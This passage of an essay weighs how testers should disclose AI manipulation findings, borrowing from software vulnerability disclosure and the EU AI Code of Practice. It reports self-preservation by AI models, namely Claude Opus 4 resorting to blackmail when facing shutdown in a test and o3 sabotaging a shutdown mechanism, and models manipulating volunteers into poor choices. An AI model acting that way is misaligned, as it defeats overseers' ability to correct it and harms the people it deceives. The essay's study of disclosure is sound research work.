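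There was no human victim here, because the engineer did not exist. Consent and privacy gave Anthropic no reason to keep quiet, so its own reputation was the main thing at stake. (Teaching other people's models to blackmail was hardly a risk, as the idea is old and the method is obvious.)

Journalists wrote in headlines that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". On social media, people objected especially to the model's "ratting", and some said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Few headlines could convey that the testers had designed the scenario so that the model had to either misbehave or be shut down, or that Anthropic had released it with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models.

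Goldman thinks other companies will probably learn from this to disclose less. They do have an incentive to. Suppose three companies' models all misbehave in a fifth of difficult scenarios. One company runs 100 scenarios and reports 20 failures, the second runs ten and reports two, and the third runs none. The most careful company has ten times as many failures to explain as the second, and the third has none.

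However, the column's examples are weak evidence that backlash makes companies secretive. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, in a form one governance expert called "meager". Both companies disclosed this little before the reaction to Claude Opus 4, so that reaction cannot have been the cause. OpenAI also opened a public page on its safety tests in the same month as Anthropic's report, which is slight evidence against the claim.

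Companies' publications since then don't suggest a retreat either. In 2026, Anthropic published the rates at which its models still blackmailed people in tests, and explained how its first attempt to fix the problem had fallen short. Google DeepMind published experiments in which its own model manipulated volunteers, and released the materials for repeating them. But these are cases that companies chose to publish. Finding out whether backlash has kept others from publishing would require a list of the tests that companies ran and never mentioned, and nobody outside the companies has one.

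Anthropic says it hopes openness will put pressure on its competitors, in what it calls a "race to the top". This can work if customers and governments treat a missing report as a bad sign, but not if they notice only the companies that publish something alarming. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Goldman quotes, says that the people who need this information are a small minority who follow the technology closely. A company could publish a detailed report for them without promoting it, but journalists also read these reports and may publicise them.

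Outside testing discourages companies from hiding faults, because somebody else may announce them. Days after OpenAI's page went up, the research group Palisade reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. The Zurich affair may have made such testing harder. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research points out that after earlier scandals, companies cited unethical research and their users' privacy as reasons to restrict outside researchers, while continuing their own experiments on those users.

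Testers who say they are withholding material to protect participants are most credible when they withhold only what that protection requires. Privacy is a good reason to withhold a transcript, but almost never a reason to withhold the fact that the manipulation worked, its success rate or the name of the model.

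## Disclosure rules from software security and forms of partial release

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program have much the same choice as testers who demonstrate manipulation, because an announcement warns users and also tells attackers where to look. Most now practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix the flaw first and everybody else later. Copying this practice for manipulation is harder to justify because nobody can patch human beings the way a company patches its software, though this counts against some parts of the practice much more than others.

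### How coordinated disclosure works

1. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers responsible for the software, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre tries to verify the report, decides whether to take it on, and then contacts the vendor itself.
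3. The vendor writes a fix and sends it to users, while the researcher keeps quiet.
4. When a deadline set in advance arrives, the researcher publishes the details, usually whether or not there is a fix.

CERT/CC (2000) announced a 45-day disclosure deadline in October 2000 and still uses it. Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious flaws, allows 90 days, but Silvanovich (2026) announced two cuts in *Policy and Disclosure*. Anthropic, whose models now find many flaws, is making a similar change (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

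| Organisation | Deadline in December 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | none |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | from 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |

The deadline exists because vendors may otherwise do nothing. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that people who find flaws often feel they have to publish, sometimes with a working attack, to force the vendor to act. A predictable date gives them a reason to wait. Google (2015) added that attackers spend much more on finding flaws than defenders do, so the most capable attackers often already know about a serious flaw. In that case, withholding it mostly keeps users from learning about it.

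Any disclosure deadline is a compromise. When the 45-day rule was new, a critic named Paller told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC answers that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation, and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help.

AI has weakened the case for delaying disclosure, because a flaw found with one model is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. If attackers have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a given flaw, it has about a 73 per cent chance of staying secret for 90 days. If their monthly chance rises to 40 per cent, the flaw has only about a 22 per cent chance of staying secret for 90 days, but a 60 per cent chance of staying secret for 30. A long delay then does little to protect users, though it still limits the damage to the vendor's reputation.

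Vendors told Project Zero that deadlines could also backfire. A vendor might rush to fix a flaw with a deadline while a more serious flaw waited, or decide that it could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich chose to shorten the period in stages partly for these reasons.

Even in software, fixes can lag far behind reports. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets security researchers use its models to look for flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the count from the company's public ledger on 2 November 2026. Of the 5,276 flaws left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Anthropic had marked 217 (about 4 per cent) as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, and had yet to report 193.

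The true figure is probably higher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the source of the count, notes that Anthropic updates its ledger only in occasional batches. VulnCheck had tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and even if all of those have fixes, the share is only about 8 per cent. Inaccurate reports cause some of the delay. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. A tester who sends a developer hundreds of unsorted transcripts might get an equally slow response.

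### Four assumptions behind the practice

Coordinated disclosure works well when an identifiable vendor can fix the flaw, the fix can reach users, and the details are much less dangerous afterwards. AI manipulation involves both a model that manipulates and a person who is susceptible, and these conditions hold better for the model than for the person.

A tester who gets a commercial chatbot to manipulate volunteers knows which company to tell, but has to tell other companies too, because the same prompt may work on their models. CERT/CC set a precedent for this by giving early notice to anyone it trusts who can help, often including vendors whose own products are unaffected. There is no vendor to notify about people's susceptibility to manipulation. The nearest equivalents are organisations whose rules limit what a person can be talked into doing, such as a bank that sets rules for large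 payments, or an AI company that decides how many people must approve a change to its safeguards.

Developers can retrain a model to refuse manipulative instructions, or instruct it to give only accurate information. But a model trained against one published scenario may behave well only in similar scenarios, as Anthropic found with its blackmail tests. Much of a chatbot's persuasive power also comes from supplying relevant information quickly, an ability no developer will remove because it is what people want from a chatbot.

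People can learn from a warning, but the lesson fades, and some people never receive the warning. Some software flaws are also hard to fix completely. CERT/CC allows more time before disclosure for flaws that require changes to a technical standard, Anthropic does the same for critical infrastructure, and Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. Human susceptibility is more like a processor flaw than an ordinary bug, because it is widespread and cannot be removed at its source. Such flaws have to be worked around. Silvanovich mentions vendors that temporarily switch off the vulnerable part of a program, and an organisation can similarly remove an employee's power to approve something alone.

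A fix for a model that runs on its developer's servers is easier to distribute than a fix for ordinary software, because every user gets the new version at once. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, describes how a fix for a phone's chip has to pass from the chip's maker to the phone's maker and then to the owner, who must install it. Models that anyone can download are harder to fix than phones, since the developer can't change the copies people already have. Public education is even slower, and it never reaches everyone.

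Even for software, the assumption that details become harmless after a fix is weak. Project Zero used to wait another 30 days after a fix before publishing details, so that users could install it. It dropped the wait because attackers can now use AI to work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately, so the wait kept little secret. Fixing one model does even less to make a manipulative prompt safe, because an attacker can use the prompt with a different model on the same kind of person.

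Transcripts and prompts become less dangerous as ordinary models become able to match them. The right time to release one therefore depends on what other models can do, and can't be set as a fixed number of days.

The argument for a disclosure deadline in software security still applies to the finding that a model can manipulate people. The developer has a strong reason to delay an embarrassing announcement, and people who use the model need to know about the danger even if it has no complete fix. Testers can therefore set a deadline for publishing the finding without promising to publish every transcript on the same day. They should be wary of making the deadline very short, though, because the quickest way for a developer to meet it is to train the model on the reported examples.

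### Ways to release part of a demonstration

Project Zero has tried something close to publishing only the outcome. Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor, it has publicly named the vendor, the product and the date when the details are due, but given no technical information. Willis calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". A tester could publish a similar notice saying which model manipulated people, what kind of decision was involved and when the developer learned of it. The notice would make the finding harder to suppress, but sceptics would be unable to check it.

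An independent reader can do some of that checking by comparing a random sample of transcripts with the tester's description. If there were 500 transcripts and one in 20 were misdescribed, a random sample of 60 would have a more than 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the misdescribed ones. The reader has to choose the sample, because a tester could leave out transcripts that don't match the description. The AI-box players used a reader mainly to rule out cheating, but in a laboratory test it is more useful for the reader to check whether the AI really manipulated the volunteer and whether the volunteer gave in for some other reason.

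Redacted or annotated excerpts let the public see what a tactic looks like. The tester can avoid picking only the most dramatic moments by writing down a selection rule before reading the transcripts, such as printing the last ten messages of every twentieth conversation. If redaction would remove what made the manipulation work, an invented conversation using the same tactic can teach readers to recognise it without exposing anybody. The publisher has to label the conversation as invented, because it isn't evidence that the tactic works.

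Vetted access lets approved researchers study the full records. Each researcher applies with a stated purpose and signs an agreement not to copy or pass on the material. A stricter version keeps the files on the tester's computer, where the researcher can run an analysis but take away only the results. Vetted access suits people who want to compare tactics or train a detector. It does little for public trust if the tester admits only people who agree that the danger is serious, so the approved researchers should include a competent sceptic.

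Leaks become more likely as more people are given access to the files. If each of 50 people had a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 per cent. With five people it would be about 5 per cent. Keeping the files in one place helps more than a strict agreement, because blaming a researcher whose laptop was stolen doesn't get the files back.

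Developers and government institutes can also share demonstrations among themselves. This is the quickest way to warn several companies about a prompt that works on all their models, and it gives attackers nothing unless the material leaks. But companies have a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and records of successful persuasion are useful to anyone building AI to sell things. A government institute with its own copy can at least notice if a company's public account is misleading.

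### GPT-2 and staged release

The best-known delayed release in AI was OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in November. Meanwhile, it let outside partners study the risks.

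Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released a model of the same size, trained on similar data, about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people on public forums had discussed misusing the model but mostly seemed to lack the technical knowledge to do it.

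The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the delay helped prevent misuse or was pointless. A delay is easier to defend if somebody uses the time, and OpenAI's partners used it to study how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. The replica suggests that withholding something may not work for long if other people can reproduce it cheaply. That concern applies to a short persuasive prompt but not to thousands of conversations with paid volunteers.

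Releasing material in stages lets a publisher stop if the early releases cause trouble, but only if the trouble is visible. A fraudster who learns something from a transcript won't report it, so a tester who published 20 transcripts and heard of no misuse after three months would have learned very little about whether to publish 200.

### What evaluators and regulators now expect

Government bodies that test AI have begun to agree on what to share. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives guidance from an international network whose members include the EU AI Office's safety unit and institutes in France and Singapore. By default, evaluators should be as open as possible. At a minimum, they should report:

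- what the test was for, and which uses of the model it is meant to represent
- what they measured and how
- which version of the model they tested, and with what settings
- the limits of the result, including the statistical uncertainty
- any conflict of interest.

The guidance gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The same caution applies to a claim that one chatbot manipulates people more often than another.

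Evaluators may withhold dangerous data, adversarial methods that would help attackers, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. What they withhold depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need everything. If a test produces a working jailbreak, the guidance recommends sending the method securely to those who can act on it and giving the public only a general description.

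This guidance is sensible, but its examples come from weapons, hacking and jailbreaks, where the dangerous part is usually a set of instructions. In a manipulation test, the sensitive part may be what a volunteer confided to a chatbot. The guidance does not list participants' privacy among its reasons to withhold, so anyone who applies it to manipulation has to add that. It also gives testers too little help with cases where nobody can tell whether a detail is dangerous. Testers who read it strictly would withhold almost any persuasive message, while those who read it loosely would release prompts that an attacker could use immediately.

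European rules deal mainly with what companies tell the regulator. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary guide that developers of the most capable models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control over the AI.

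For each risk, a developer that signs the code must write scenarios of how harm might occur, test the model, estimate the danger and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must finish this process before putting the model on the market, and keep watching for problems afterwards. It must also give the AI Office, which enforces these rules, an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential.

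The public gets much less information. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers must keep detailed records for at least ten years, but they have to publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to reduce risk. Models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. The code doesn't require developers to publish transcripts, and it doesn't bind university teams that test someone else's model.

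Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August, including the duty to address harmful manipulation. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Chatbots must now also tell users that they are talking to an AI, although such a label did not reduce persuasion in the British experiment on disclosure.

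Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act's ban on manipulative practices applies when they cause significant harm or are likely to, but researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to volunteers. Their experiments looked for smaller effects, such as a poor choice with a little money at stake. A developer could therefore find that its model manipulates volunteers and still argue that it has no evidence of harmful manipulation in the legal sense. Publishing the measured effect, and not just whether the model passed, would let outsiders judge that argument.

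Recent model reports vary in how much they reveal. Akbulut and colleagues note that several developers mention harmful manipulation or something close to it in their reports on new models, but that standards for testing it are still at an early stage. Google DeepMind first released results for Gemini 3 Pro in the model's 2025 report, when people were deciding whether to use the model. The full paper followed months later, in March 2026, and added figures for how often the model used manipulative tactics, with and without instructions to do so, along with detailed results by subject and country.

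### A plan for 500 transcripts

Suppose a university team has a commercial chatbot recommend the worse of two savings accounts to 2,000 volunteers, using one of eight tactics on each. Afterwards, 500 of them (25 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2 points) choose the worse account, compared with 10 per cent of a control group that only read about the accounts. The team has 500 transcripts of apparent success, but about 200 of those volunteers would probably have chosen badly without manipulation, and nobody can tell which ones. This is worth stating whenever the team releases any of the transcripts.

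The plan below assumes that the volunteers agreed beforehand to confidential sharing with the developer and researchers. After the conversation, the team asks separately whether it may publish anything a volunteer wrote.

| Material | Audience | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own transcript and a correction | each volunteer | same day | undoes the false belief and lets them withdraw |
| All 500 transcripts, a sample of failures, and the prompts | the developer and one government institute | within 2 weeks | lets them reproduce the problem and check a fix |
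| A notice naming the model and the kind of decision | the public | within 2 weeks | makes the finding hard to bury |
| Success rates, method, list of tactics and an independent reader's report | the public | day 90, fixed or not | allows scrutiny and gives attackers little |
| Annotated excerpts for six tactics, beside honest sales pitches | the public, especially teachers and banks | day 90 | teaches people to recognise the tactics |
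| 24 full transcripts, four for each of the six tactics | the public | day 180 | shows how the conversations developed |
| The remaining transcripts, with results, and the failures | vetted researchers | from day 90, with a yearly review | supports detectors without supplying a public training set |
| The exact prompts | vetted researchers, then the public | from day 90, then once they offer no advantage | avoids handing attackers a ready-made tool |

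The team keeps the other two tactics out of the public excerpts and transcripts so it can use them to test defences. The vetted researchers who build detectors don't see conversations with those tactics either. The list of tactics still names all eight, because readers need to know what the success rates cover.

The 90 days give the developer time to try a fix that covers more than the reported conversations, and the government institute can test the fix on the two reserved tactics. If the developer hasn't replied after 15 days, the institute takes over contacting them, much as Anthropic plans to bring in a coordinator for unanswered reports. If evidence shows that someone is already using a tactic to cheat people, the team should publish a description and a warning within a week. Both CERT/CC and Anthropic shorten their deadlines for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

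By day 180 the team can check 24 transcripts line by line and show each volunteer the edited version. It should choose the transcripts at random from volunteers who agree to publication, and report how many refused. If only 150 of the 500 agree, the team should tell readers that the published conversations may be unusually tame.

The condition for releasing the prompts is harder to apply. The team could repeat the experiment with a freely available model. The model would follow the original prompt with half the volunteers and a plain instruction to sell the worse account with the other half. Distinguishing a 25 per cent success rate from a 20 per cent one would take about 1,100 people in each half, which is expensive for a decision about one prompt. The government institute might instead run one comparison a year for prompts from many teams.

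People who favour publication would accept most of the early steps but object to waiting 90 days to describe the tactics. The wait gives the developer time to change its model, but it doesn't help customers of other chatbots, and it delays warnings that a bank could otherwise give its staff immediately. The objection is reasonable if the tactics are familiar, such as false urgency. In that case, the team could publish the list immediately and delay only tactics that seem new.

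They would also object to the indefinite restriction on the remaining transcripts. An outsider who suspects that the team has mistaken good arguments for manipulation can read 24 conversations, but has to trust the team or its chosen readers about the rest. The yearly review helps only if the team has to give a fresh reason for withholding. Otherwise the team will renew the restriction out of habit.

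Opponents would question the 24 transcripts more than anything else. With only four conversations per tactic, there are too few to train a good detector, though readers could still decide from them that the victims were foolish. If the annotated excerpts already teach the tactics and an independent reader has verified the results, opponents can reasonably ask what the full transcripts add. A supporter would answer that a verified summary is somebody else's judgement, and that people who doubt the manipulation happened need to see at least a few whole conversations.

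The two sides might also disagree about the notice in the second week. It contains no technique, but attackers could learn from it that one particular chatbot can sell people a bad savings account. Fraudsters are unlikely to be surprised by this if the chatbot is a popular commercial model. The notice would be riskier if the 500 people had been the staff who approve a company's AI safety tests. In that case, the team would do better to brief everyone in that job before announcing anything.
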